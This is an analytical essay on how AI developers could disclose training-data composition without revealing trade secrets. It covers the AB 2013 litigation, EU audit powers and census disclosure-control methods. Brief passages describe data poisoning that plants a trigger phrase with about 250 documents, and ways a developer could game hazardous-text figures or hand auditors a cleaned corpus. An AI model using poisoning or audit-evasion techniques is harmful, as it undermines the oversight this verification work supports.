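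Attackers may not need even that large a share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase by adding documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on far more clean text.

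The risk that attackers will plant documents in training data is a good reason to withhold the names of small websites that anyone can edit and the exact rules a filter uses to choose pages, but a poor reason to withhold aggregate figures. An attacker who knows that 3% of a corpus is about medicine can't work out from that where to put a document. Naming Common Crawl also gives attackers little help, because so many developers say they use it that attackers can already assume most do.

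Information about sources can help defenders too. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, says one public benefit of AB 2013 is that outsiders could assess a model's exposure to poisoning. They could also assess whether its developer had trained it on the questions in a safety test.

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and some systems built for national defence. xAI takes these exemptions as proof that California knows the information is commercially valuable. But California could just as easily have added them because it was worried about attackers, which would be little evidence that xAI's data is valuable to Google or OpenAI.

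Disclosing the percentage of hazardous text in training data raises a different concern, because it could point an attacker to the model whose data kept the most virology. That risk seems highest for open-weight models, since users can train them to stop refusing requests. But a determined attacker can learn more about the hazardous capabilities of these models by testing several of them than by reading the percentages.

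### Which facts a rival could use

A fact about training data is commercially sensitive if a rival doesn't know it, can act on it, and couldn't learn it more easily some other way. By this test, some of the facts that safety analysts want are among the least sensitive. The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured what each fact is worth to a rival.

| Fact | What a rival gains | What an attacker gains | Commercial sensitivity |
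|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a little-known source that others can buy or crawl | The source itself | Somewhere to plant text, if outsiders can post there | High |
| Working design of a quality filter | A tool for its own data | Clues for writing text that passes the filter | High |
| Exact proportions of the mixture | A starting point for its own search | Little | Medium |
| Rounded share of the corpus on one topic | A hint about priorities | Little | Low |
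| Share of hazardous text left after filtering | Almost nothing | A hint about which model knows more | Very low |

Even rounded topic shares can reveal some of a developer's strategy. If xAI reported that 10% of its corpus was legal text and a rival had only 1%, the rival would learn that xAI was pursuing lawyers as customers, but not which archive to buy. A figure for all of biology would reveal more about strategy than one for papers on making viruses more transmissible, because developers compete to sell models to drug companies.

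The share of hazardous text left after filtering has little value to a competitor, which can't improve its own model by learning that another developer missed 4% of the papers it meant to delete. The competitor would benefit from knowing how to remove such papers without harming the model's other abilities, but that is a fact about the filter's design. A high figure might embarrass the developer or bring a lawsuit, but that doesn't make it a trade secret, because a trade secret must be valuable to someone who could use it.

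### Whether a summary touches the secret

Hattingh accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets about training data, but doubts that AB 2013 requires it to disclose them. If xAI had found a new rule for curating data that produces some ability more efficiently than published methods, it could state that it curates and filters its data without revealing the rule. It could also keep secret how it divides datasets between pretraining and post-training, because the law doesn't require that information. Hattingh adds that clues to a secret, or even partial disclosure of it, are not enough to make the law a taking in itself. xAI would have to show a more direct connection.

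The behaviour of other companies supports this reply. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California summaries without suing. Those summaries are general, and if the state's attorney general accepts them, xAI would probably have to show why its own would reveal more. xAI has also weakened its case somewhat by saying in a footnote that it has already posted a high-level disclosure "that does not reveal its trade secrets". Its remaining fear is that California will find the disclosure inadequate and demand more.

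Hattingh's reply works well for the law as companies now apply it, but only because they disclose so little. A sentence such as "we filter our data" protects the curation rule, but a safety analyst can't learn from it what the filter removed. If California demanded enough detail to be useful, xAI's argument would be stronger, particularly its claim of a regulatory taking, which doesn't require the law to destroy a secret completely. The reply therefore doesn't settle whether a government could require measured figures.

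The courts' test for regulatory takings suggests that a state could require developers to disclose some useful details even if they are trade secrets. Publishing the share of hazardous text left after filtering would do little economic damage, and the public has a strong interest in knowing it. Partly for this reason, Hattingh expects laws about catastrophic risk to survive challenges more easily than AB 2013. The public interest in the topics AB 2013 covers is less obvious, and Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might satisfy part of it.

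The test also considers what a company could have expected, and AB 2013 is vulnerable on this point. It covers models released since January 2022, although legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, after xAI had begun building its datasets. Hattingh answers that nobody could count on permanent secrecy in a new industry, in a state that already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. That may be right, but a new law could avoid the dispute by covering only models that developers begin training after it passes. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court found that a pesticide maker had a claim only over data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

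Legislators can also exempt trade secrets from disclosure. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that makes takings claims less likely, though it may also undermine some of the law's aims. If developers decide what counts as a secret, one with an embarrassing filter could redact the figure analysts most need. A law could prevent this by listing a few figures that developers may not redact, starting with those least useful to a rival.

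## The case for showing the data to auditors instead of the public

A law that barred developers from redacting certain figures would still give outsiders only the figures legislators had thought of. Confidential audits would let vetted examiners see much more. An examiner who learns that a filter missed some virology papers can ask which papers they were, what languages they were in, and how many times the model trained on them. The answers may reveal exactly how the filter works, but rivals and attackers never see them.

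The best argument for audits is that they can show whether a developer's figures are true. The AI Accountability Lab couldn't check public summaries against a corpus, and it would have the same problem with a published percentage. Similarly, investors never see a company's invoices, but they have more reason to trust its profit figure if an independent accountant has seen them.

### Three levels of access

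*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information that developers could give outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. The paper uses "dual-use" to mean knowledge with both helpful and harmful applications, such as how viruses spread.

| Level | What the evaluator learns about training data |
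|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and websites, included dual-use topics, the model specification (a document on how the model should behave), and the subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training |
| Substantial | The share of data that is dual-use, an estimate of how much of it got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and modality |
| Comprehensive | The composition of the corpus in figures, the methods for curating data and generating synthetic data, and controlled queries on the datasets |

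At the minimal level, an evaluator might learn that the corpus included virology but not how much. The substantial level adds the amounts, which help the evaluator decide what to test. If a filter caught 99% of dangerous biology papers in English but only 70% in Russian, for example, the evaluator could ask the model more questions in Russian. The comprehensive level also lets the evaluator check the developer's figures against the data.

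Charnock and colleagues borrow most of their safeguards from other industries. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and use temporary accounts that show them only what they need. Logs record which files the evaluators open, and evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a room at the developer's offices. These measures work less well against an evaluator who reviews several companies and unintentionally carries ideas between them.

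The researchers combine these levels with access to the model and time for testing to make three packages. Their middle package includes only minimal information about training data, even though they think developers could probably manage the risks of the substantial level. They match this package to the "state of the art" in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. No leading company appears to have gone beyond the minimal level, so this bases the standard on what companies have been willing to disclose. An estimate of how much hazardous text got past the filters would be almost useless to a rival, so it could reasonably go in the lowest package.

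Evaluators also need time to use what they learn. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act already gives the AI Office a legal way to get this information. Developers must keep technical documentation for the Office, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies" (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The amount of detail depends on the model's size and risk (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*). Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

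*Article 91* also lets the European Commission demand any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to do so. Developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so inventing a figure would be risky.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted rules for its own evaluations of models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the same access as a developer's employees, including to source code and model weights, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. The regulation's list of examples doesn't include training data. Employee-level access might cover it, but a developer could argue that the rules apply only to the model, so Article 91 looks like the safer way to get the data.

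In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and that developers whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions. The Office had previously relied on informal talks, and WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the Office still prefers to start with them.

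Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that had not published a training data summary. In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The EU could use the same power to ask how much virology material got past a filter, but there is no public sign that it has.

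### Who decides what is secret

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that developers should not decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret. It relies on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case at the EU's Court of Justice in which a credit-scoring company cited trade secrets to avoid fully answering a person's request for information about their data. The court held that the company must at least show the disputed information to a court or authority, which then decides how much the person may see. EU countries can't pass laws that automatically put trade secrets ahead of such requests.

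Margoni and King would apply the same approach to training data. A developer would have to prove that disclosure would reveal a real trade secret and that secrecy was necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would then give a reasoned decision, which a court could review. Even a developer that won would have to publish basic facts about its data, such as the sources, languages and period covered. Sensitive details, such as the exact composition of a proprietary dataset, would go only to the authorities, perhaps in a secure computing environment.

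A large collection of public web pages is probably not itself a trade secret. The rules for selecting the pages are a more plausible candidate, so an auditor could publish quite a lot about what a corpus contains while keeping those rules confidential.

The Commission already has a similar procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) shows that the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claims for each document and provide a redacted version that readers can still understand. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets.

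The credit-scoring case is a less useful precedent for safety analysts, however. The person in that case had a legal right to information about their own data, and copyright holders have their own rights to enforce. A researcher who wants to predict biological risks has no comparable right, and would probably depend on the AI Office to ask for information on the public's behalf.

### A precedent in official statistics

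The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let outside researchers study confidential business records. The first opened in Boston in 1994, and there are now more than 30, many of them at universities. The US Census Bureau runs the network with other agencies. Its records include the output and costs of individual factories, which those factories' competitors would like to see. Access works like this:

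1. Researchers propose a project, and the agencies that hold the data decide whether it needs confidential records and has a permitted purpose.
2. The researchers pass a background check and swear to protect the data for life. Anyone who reveals it can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.
3. They work on restricted computers, usually at one of the centres, and can't copy the data.
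4. Government reviewers check every result before it leaves, using disclosure control rules.

The published results can still be informative. Chad Syverson, an economist who used Census factory records, found large differences in productivity between factories in the same narrow industry. On average, a factory at the 90th percentile made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Readers can't tell from these results which factories were productive.

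A similar centre could hold training data. Text would be easy to store, since 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Researchers could test whether the amount of hazardous text predicts a model's abilities, and reviewers independent of the developers could check the results. Developers would worry about theft, so it might be better to bring approved researchers to the data than to copy the data to a new site.

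The main difference is that a study of a single corpus describes one company, whose details aren't hidden the way each factory's are in an average over hundreds. Reviewers would therefore have to decide which facts about that company were safe to publish. Approval would also have to be faster, because projects at the existing centres often take months to start, and developers release new models every few months.

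### How a developer could game a figure

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents about making viruses more dangerous, and a developer's classifier recognises 60,000 of them. The developer deletes those and reruns the classifier to count what is left. The classifier finds nothing, so the developer reports, perhaps in good faith, that no hazardous documents remain, when there are still 40,000.

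An auditor would measure the remaining data with a different classifier and have experts label a sample by hand. The labels show the classifier's sensitivity, s, which is the share of hazardous documents it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless documents it flags by mistake. If the classifier flags a share q of the corpus, the true share of hazardous documents is roughly

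p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a classifier flags 0.05% of documents, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the true share of documents with the targeted content is about 0.067%, a third higher than the flagged share. The auditor has to estimate both rates on the filtered corpus, because a classifier that worked well on the original data may do much worse on the documents the filter missed.

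Running a second classifier is cheap. One with 100 million parameters needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations to process 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 2,100 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, and cost roughly $6,000 at $3 an hour. The experts' time would probably cost more.

Random samples are less useful for finding rare text. If experts check 100,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident only that the true share of hazardous documents is below about 0.003%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that could still mean 450 million tokens of hazardous text, if the documents are of similar length. Auditors should therefore also check documents that scored just below the filter's cut-off, where they are more likely to find hazardous documents that the filter missed.

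The choice of denominator can also mislead. Two billion tokens of advanced virology is 5% of a 40-billion-token biology collection, 0.2% of a 1-trillion-token science collection, and 0.013% of the whole 15-trillion-token corpus. All three percentages are correct, so a developer can publish the smallest, or make it even smaller by adding synthetic text on other subjects. An auditor would ask for the number of virology tokens and how many times the model was trained on them.

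Developers have other ways to make a figure look better:

| Developer's choice | Effect on the figure | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Count only pretraining data | Omits hazardous text from later stages | The datasets for every stage of training |
| Measure only English text | Omits hazardous text in other languages | Results for each language and modality |
| Define "hazardous" narrowly | Omits useful material just outside the definition | The definition and borderline documents |
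| Measure an early version of the corpus | Omits data added later | Whether the measured files match the ones used in training |

### Linking the data to the model

The last check in the table is the hardest, because a developer could show the auditor a cleaned-up copy of the corpus. The developer can make this more difficult by committing itself to the data before training:

1. It runs each document through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one letter changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different documents with the same code.
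2. It combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single code remains.
3. It gives the auditor this final code, which is only 32 bytes long but commits the developer to every document in the corpus.
4. The auditor later asks for documents at random. The developer supplies each one with the codes that link it to the final code, which takes about 30 codes per document for a corpus of a billion documents.

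Adding random characters to each document before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses about what the corpus contains. The whole procedure requires few resources, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on those documents.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check that a developer trained a model on the data it disclosed. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and gives them to the auditor along with the data and code. The auditor repeats short stretches of training and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. The method also uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a saved copy isn't unusually good at predicting the documents it should have just seen, the developer may have swapped them for others.

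In tests that included a model with 124 million parameters, the method caught many kinds of cheating. Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run would cost an auditor about $1 million. Small additions to the training data are harder to detect, which is a serious weakness because about 250 planted documents can be enough to change how a model behaves.

The auditor still has to see the data, code and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this, because they let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built such a system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). A developer publishes codes that commit it to its data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for a property of the data, such as the share of documents that a given classifier flags.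 The developer calculates the answer and proves it is correct. The researchers demonstrated the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

These proofs still take far too long to generate for the largest models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one step of training an image model with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes, while checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger.

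Newer methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday's *ZKPROV* (2025) takes a few seconds for models with up to 8 billion parameters. It links a model to an approved dataset but doesn't prove that the developer carried out each step of training correctly.

Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs a program and signs a record of what it ran. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip, which the developer usually controls. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract the signing keys from such chips, with physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient before they are reliable at scale. For now, an auditor who can see the data is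 the more practical choice. Zero-knowledge proofs may first become useful for proving a single property of a random sample, which would take far less computation than proving a whole training run.

### Objections to confidential audits

Few people are qualified to do these audits, because an auditor needs to understand both large datasets and a field such as virology, and can't work for the developers. Margoni and King warn that a lack of capacity at the authorities could limit transparency. Cheap computing makes it easier to run classifiers, but not to judge borderline papers.

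Auditors may also be too lenient with companies whose cooperation they need. Martino Lena (2026) recounts in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Voluntary audits depend on developers' decisions like these. The EU's rules are better in this respect because the Commission chooses its own experts. It must consider any contracts those experts have had with developers in at least the past 12 months, though a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them.

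Martino Lena mainly objects that even with full access, regulators would judge developers by the developers' own definitions. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but it was a judgement rather than a measurement. Martino Lena wants regulators to keep a public list of such judgements so that others can compare and challenge them. For training data, regulators could go further and write a shared definition of hazardous text, with a set of labelled documents for testing every developer's classifier.

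The public may also find an auditor's conclusion hard to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Outsiders can't tell from this how closely the results agreed. A statement that an auditor found a developer's filtering "adequate" would be no more informative, and nobody could use it to compare two models.

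Confidentiality would also hold back wider research. Researchers need comparable figures for many models to find out which data figures predict dangerous abilities, and private audits wouldn't provide them. A research data centre would help, but only for approved projects. Auditors could help more by publishing the figures they have checked, with their definitions, denominators and margins of error. Developers could still keep their documents and filters secret.

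## The case for publishing measured figures protected as a census office protects them

Statistical offices have published detailed tables about businesses for decades while keeping each firm's answers confidential. Supporters of measured figures want to treat training data the same way. Developers would report numbers, and an office would round, group or withhold any that would reveal trade secrets. Anyone could then compare models, which isn't possible when an auditor's findings stay private.

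Census offices are used to publishing for readers who compete with the firms in the tables. County Business Patterns, a US series on jobs and payroll by industry and county, covers more than 8 million workplaces. Businesses use it to judge markets, set sales quotas and plan budgets, according to the Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023). The law forbids the Bureau from revealing any one firm's figures to them. *A New Threat to Economic Data*, from the American think tank EIG, gives an example of how a published total could reveal those figures anyway. If a county has two breweries and the Bureau publishes their total employment, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs.

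### Ranges, rounding and swapping

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's handbook for American agencies, *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (Working Paper 22, 2005), describes the main ways to prevent this. The easiest is to publish less detail, by merging two rows of a table or giving a range instead of a number. The Social Security Administration did not allow tables that would reveal someone's age to within five years or their monthly benefit to within $50. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* says the Bureau sometimes publishes a range where it would otherwise withhold a business figure completely.

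Rounding also hides detail, and an agency can choose at random whether to round up or down. Suppose it rounds to multiples of 5 and the true figure is 12. It publishes 15 with a probability of 2/5 and 10 with a probability of 3/5, which averages 12. But if it rounds each cell separately, the rows may no longer add up to their totals, and readers may mistake this for an arithmetic error. Controlled rounding chooses the directions together so that the rows still add up. The UK's ONS combines rounding with a minimum size in what it calls the 10-5 rule.

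Swapping changes the records before they are made into tables. For the 2000 census, the Census Bureau matched households that were unusual for their neighbourhood with households elsewhere that shared certain key characteristics, then exchanged the rest of their data. The totals for the matched characteristics stayed the same, and nobody who found an unusual household in the tables could be sure it was really in that neighbourhood.

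A developer could do something similar by swapping the source labels on pairs of documents that have the same length but different topics. The totals for each topic and each source would stay exact, while the figures for each topic within a source would become less reliable. This would suit safety analysts, who usually need the topics more than the sources. However, swapping works best for hiding small contributors. If one publisher supplied 80 billion tokens on one topic, a developer would have to swap the labels on a large share of that text to hide the contribution.

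### The p% rule on a fictional corpus

Business figures need a more careful test than household counts because one big firm can account for most of a total. The table below shows a fictional corpus of 10,000 billion tokens, with figures in billions.

| Topic | Web | Licensed | Synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 200 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| Computer security | 70 | 10 | 120 | 200 |
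| All else | 7,230 | 900 | 1,370 | 9,500 |
| Total | 7,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Suppose one publisher supplied 80 billion of the 90 billion licensed life-science tokens, a second supplied 8 billion, and several small publishers supplied the other 2 billion. The second publisher can subtract its own 8 billion from the published total and estimate that the largest supplied 82 billion. This estimate is only 2.5% too high, close enough to be useful in the next round of licence negotiations.

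The p% rule tells an agency when to withhold such a figure. If T is the total for the cell, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the agency calculates

S = x₁ − (100 / p) × (T − x₁ − x₂)

and withholds the cell if S is above zero. The part in the second pair of brackets is what remains after removing the two largest contributors. The second largest has the best chance of estimating the largest, and this remainder is the only part of the cell it doesn't know. If the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution, it hides too little. With p = 10, S is 80 − 10 × 2 = 60, so the agency withholds the cell.

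Agencies choose p themselves, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology advises them to name the rule but keep the value of p secret. In its example, an agency uses p = 20 and hides a figure so that readers can place it only between 80 and 120. A reader who knows that p is 20 can work out that the figure is exactly 100, because the range extends 20% on either side of it.

### Why withholding one cell isn't enough

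In business tables, the letter D marks a withheld figure, according to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure*. Putting a D in the licensed life-science cell would achieve nothing on its own, because anyone could take the row total of 300 and subtract 200 and 10. The agency therefore has to hide the synthetic life-science cell too. The column totals would then give both figures back, so it also hides the licensed and synthetic cells for computer security:

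| Topic | Web | Licensed | Synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 200 | D | D | 300 |
| Computer security | 70 | D | D | 200 |
| All else | 7,230 | 900 | 1,370 | 9,500 |
| Total | 7,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Readers can still work out that the two hidden life-science figures add up to 100, as do the two hidden licensed figures. They can therefore tell only that the figure whose true value is 90 lies between 0 and 100. The second publisher can now conclude only that the largest publisher supplied at most 92 billion tokens, which is 15% above the true amount.

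This protection can fail if one firm appears in several cells. Suppose the largest publisher also supplied all 10 billion licensed tokens on computer security. Readers can use the column total to work out that the two hidden licensed cells add up to 100 billion tokens, of which this publisher supplied 90 billion. The second publisher can subtract its own 8 billion and estimate the largest publisher's total at 92 billion, which is only about 2% too high. The agency would have to hide more cells. Larger tables are even harder to protect. In one of the handbook's examples, every row and column has at least two hidden cells, yet a reader can recover one exactly by adding two rows and subtracting two columns. Agencies use software to check for this. Later work on reconstruction attacks, which combine many published figures to recover hidden ones, has made the problem look worse.

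The safety analyst loses some information when cells are withheld, but less than it might seem. The analyst can no longer see that 120 billion of the 200 billion tokens on computer security are synthetic, only that the figure is between 30 billion and 130 billion. But the totals for life sciences and computer security are still exact, and they are probably more useful than the hidden figures for judging what the model knows. The agency could also say how many publishers supplied each hidden cell. The Census Bureau publishes the number of workplaces even in cells where it withholds their sales, because it doesn't regard the count as a disclosure.

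### Changing the figures instead of hiding them

*Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (Evans, Zayatz and Slanta, 1998) proposed altering each workplace's figures slightly before adding them up. The agency randomly assigns each company a direction, up or down, then multiplies the figures for each of the company's workplaces by a number near 1.1 for up or near 0.9 for down. A workplace's multiplier stays the same in every table, so the tables agree. Across all companies the multipliers average 1, so the totals have no consistent bias.

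In the fictional corpus, the agency could treat publishers the way a census office treats companies. If it multiplied the largest contribution by 1.11, the second by 0.89 and the rest by 1.12, the published total would be about 98 instead of 90. If the second publisher then subtracted its own 8 to estimate the largest contribution, it would get about 90, almost 13% above the true 80. In a cell with many contributors of similar size, most of the changes cancel out, so this method alters figures most where one contributor dominates.

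The three researchers tested this on a Census Bureau survey of company research spending, using a table with 77 non-zero cells. Eleven of these were sensitive, meaning they failed the agency's disclosure rule, and suppressing them would have required hiding 12 others. Over 1,000 runs, noise changed the sensitive cells by an average of 11.1% and those 12 by only 2.8%. The noise wasn't perfectly targeted, as 7 of the 66 non-sensitive cells typically moved by 7% or more, and one sensitive cell moved by less than 7%.

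The Census Bureau adopted the method for County Business Patterns starting with the 2007 data. Readers of a related series could see roughly how much the noise had changed each figure, because the bureau's *Noise Range Flags* gives one letter for changes below 2%, another for 2% to 5%, and a third for anything larger.

The Census Bureau can no longer use this method for new tables, however, because in June 2026 the Department of Commerce declared any use of noise contrary to its policies. The department ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) notes that after the 2020 census the Census Bureau had used noise based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published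 result. The Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* now warns that its description is out of date while the Bureau looks for a replacement. The Bureau of Economic Analysis was moving from suppression to noise when the ban came, and *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2026) had described that change only two months earlier.

The order gives no reason. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that officials have since said noise erodes trust in statistics because advanced techniques are hard to explain. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) objects that the order leaves both agencies with two of the oldest and crudest methods of protection. This may well be a serious loss for the census, but it matters much less for training data, because this kind of noise does little to hide one developer's proportions.

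### The developer is the only contributor

The main objection to borrowing a census office's methods is that they hide one contributor among several. They can stop one publisher from learning what another supplied, but developers worry more about other developers. A table about xAI's corpus describes xAI alone, so no other developer's data is mixed in to hide xAI's.

When a cell has a single contributor, the total T equals x₁ and nothing else remains in the cell, so the p% formula gives S = x₁. That is above zero for any p the agency chooses, so a census office that applied its usual rules to one developer's table would have to withhold every cell that isn't empty and mark it with a D.

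Noise has a different weakness here, because it can hide totals without hiding proportions. If the office multiplies all of a developer's figures by 1.1, the 300 billion life-science tokens become 330 billion and the corpus grows to 11,000 billion, but the share is still exactly 3%. Slightly different multipliers for different parts of the corpus would hardly help. If they all lay between 1.09 and 1.12, a rival could still place the share between about 2.9% and 3.1%. Evans and colleagues gave a company's workplaces similar multipliers to hide the company's total size, but developers mostly want to hide their proportions. An office could draw a separate multiplier for each topic from a wider range, but it would have to keep each topic's multiplier the same from one release to the next. Otherwise, rivals could average out the noise when the data stayed the same.

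Large firms make confidentiality difficult in ordinary business statistics too. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) points out that methods designed for data about people try to mask unusual records, but in business data those records are the large companies that researchers need to study. The problem is greater in AI, where analysts care most about a handful of developers.

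### Pooling the figures

One reply is to have developers report to a statistical office that publishes only combined figures. Suppose five developers have 3,000, 1,000, 600, 300 and 100 million tokens of hazardous biology left after filtering. The office publishes the total of 5,000 million. The second developer can subtract its own 1,000 million and estimate the largest figure at 4,000 million, which is a third too high. The other three developers' figures add up to 1,000 million, well above 10% of the largest figure, so the total passes the p% rule.

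Analysts could use totals like this one to follow the industry over time. They would learn that the average developer has 1 billion tokens of this text, but not that one developer has thirty times as much as another, or which developer that is. This is a serious drawback because people deploy a particular developer's model.

The rule could also block publication when analysts most need the figures. If the largest developer had 20,000 million tokens instead of 3,000 million, the other three would still have only 1,000 million between them, which is less than 10% of the largest developer's figure. The office would have to withhold the total because one developer was so much worse than the rest. Researchers might still study the separate figures in a secure data centre, but the public would see neither those figures nor the total.

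### Wide ranges and limits on a rival's estimate

Wide ranges let an office publish figures under each developer's name. The EU template already uses ranges for size. Its middle range for text is so wide that it is almost useless, but an office could choose better ones. In the fictional corpus, life sciences make up 3% of the tokens and computer security 2%. If the office used a range of 1% to 5%, a rival would learn only that each topic had between 100 and 500 billion tokens. The analyst would learn that neither topic was negligible or dominant, but not that one had 50% more text than the other.

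For hazardous text, bands can be much wider and still be informative, because the amounts may differ enormously between developers. A careful filter might leave 20 million tokens where a careless one leaves 2 billion, and even bands that each cover a factor of ten would separate the two. But such bands would hide a developer's reduction from 90 million to 20 million, and would exaggerate a change from 99 million to 101 million.

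An office could also set a direct limit on how closely a rival may estimate each figure, which keeps the aim of the p% rule without requiring other contributors. If the limit were 25%, a developer with a true share of 2% could publish the 1% to 5% band, since both ends are more than 25% away from the truth. A developer with a share of 1.1% could not, because the lower end would be too close. Widening the band for that developer would let readers guess that its share was near an edge. Bands centred on the true figure are worse, because their midpoint reveals it. Fixed bands seem to be the practical choice, even though a few developers with shares near the edges could not publish theirs.

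The handbook describes a related test, the pq rule, that takes into account what competitors already know. If they can estimate a figure to within q% before publication, the agency makes sure they can't estimate it to within p% afterwards. The ratio q/p measures how much they gain. A rival that can already estimate the share of computer code in a developer's training data to within 30% gains little from a published range that narrows this to 25%. But the office would have to find out what rivals know, and the developer asking for protection has an incentive to say they know nothing.

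Rivals and safety analysts read the same table, so any limit on what a rival can learn from it applies equally to the analyst. Analysts lose less if the limits vary by figure and are loosest for the figures least useful to a rival, such as the share of hazardous text left after filtering. Census offices don't usually vary their limits this way, because they promise to protect whatever a firm tells them.

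### Publishing without protection

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also describes a precedent for publishing figures that fail the usual rules. Certain US Energy Information Administration figures on energy supply came from few companies, some of them very large, so hiding every sensitive cell would have made the tables nearly useless. The agency announced that it planned to publish the figures without protection and asked for comments. If it went ahead, it warned companies when it collected the data that a knowledgeable reader might be able to estimate their answers.

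This fits AI developers better than the usual census rules do, because there are few of them, they differ greatly in size, and the public has a strong reason to want the figures. It means openly giving up some confidentiality instead of finding a method to preserve it. The warning would have to come before developers submit their figures, since the US Supreme Court protected Monsanto's data only where the law had promised to keep it confidential.

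Some agencies also publish a sensitive cell if the firms in it sign a waiver, and America's agricultural statistics service renewed such agreements every five years. A developer with a good filter might be glad to sign, and its competitors would then have to explain why they hadn't. But the developers with the worst figures would be the least likely to sign, so waivers alone wouldn't give analysts the figures they most need.

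### What a disclosure form could contain

A form based on these ideas would have five parts. The last column below shows possible entries for the fictional corpus. The entries for topics and synthetic text come from the corpus table, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Part | How the office would publish it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | Fixed bands under a public taxonomy | Life sciences 1–5%, computer security 1–5% |
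| Hazardous text before and after filtering | One significant figure, using a named classifier | Biology: 0.03% before, 0.0006% after |
| Language shares | One significant figure, down to 0.01% | English 60%, Korean 1%, Breton under 0.01% |
| Synthetic text | Nearest 5 percentage points, with the names of the models that wrote it | 15%, from one earlier model by the same developer |
| Post-training data by purpose | Number of examples, in tenfold bands | Refusing dangerous requests: 10,000 to 100,000 |

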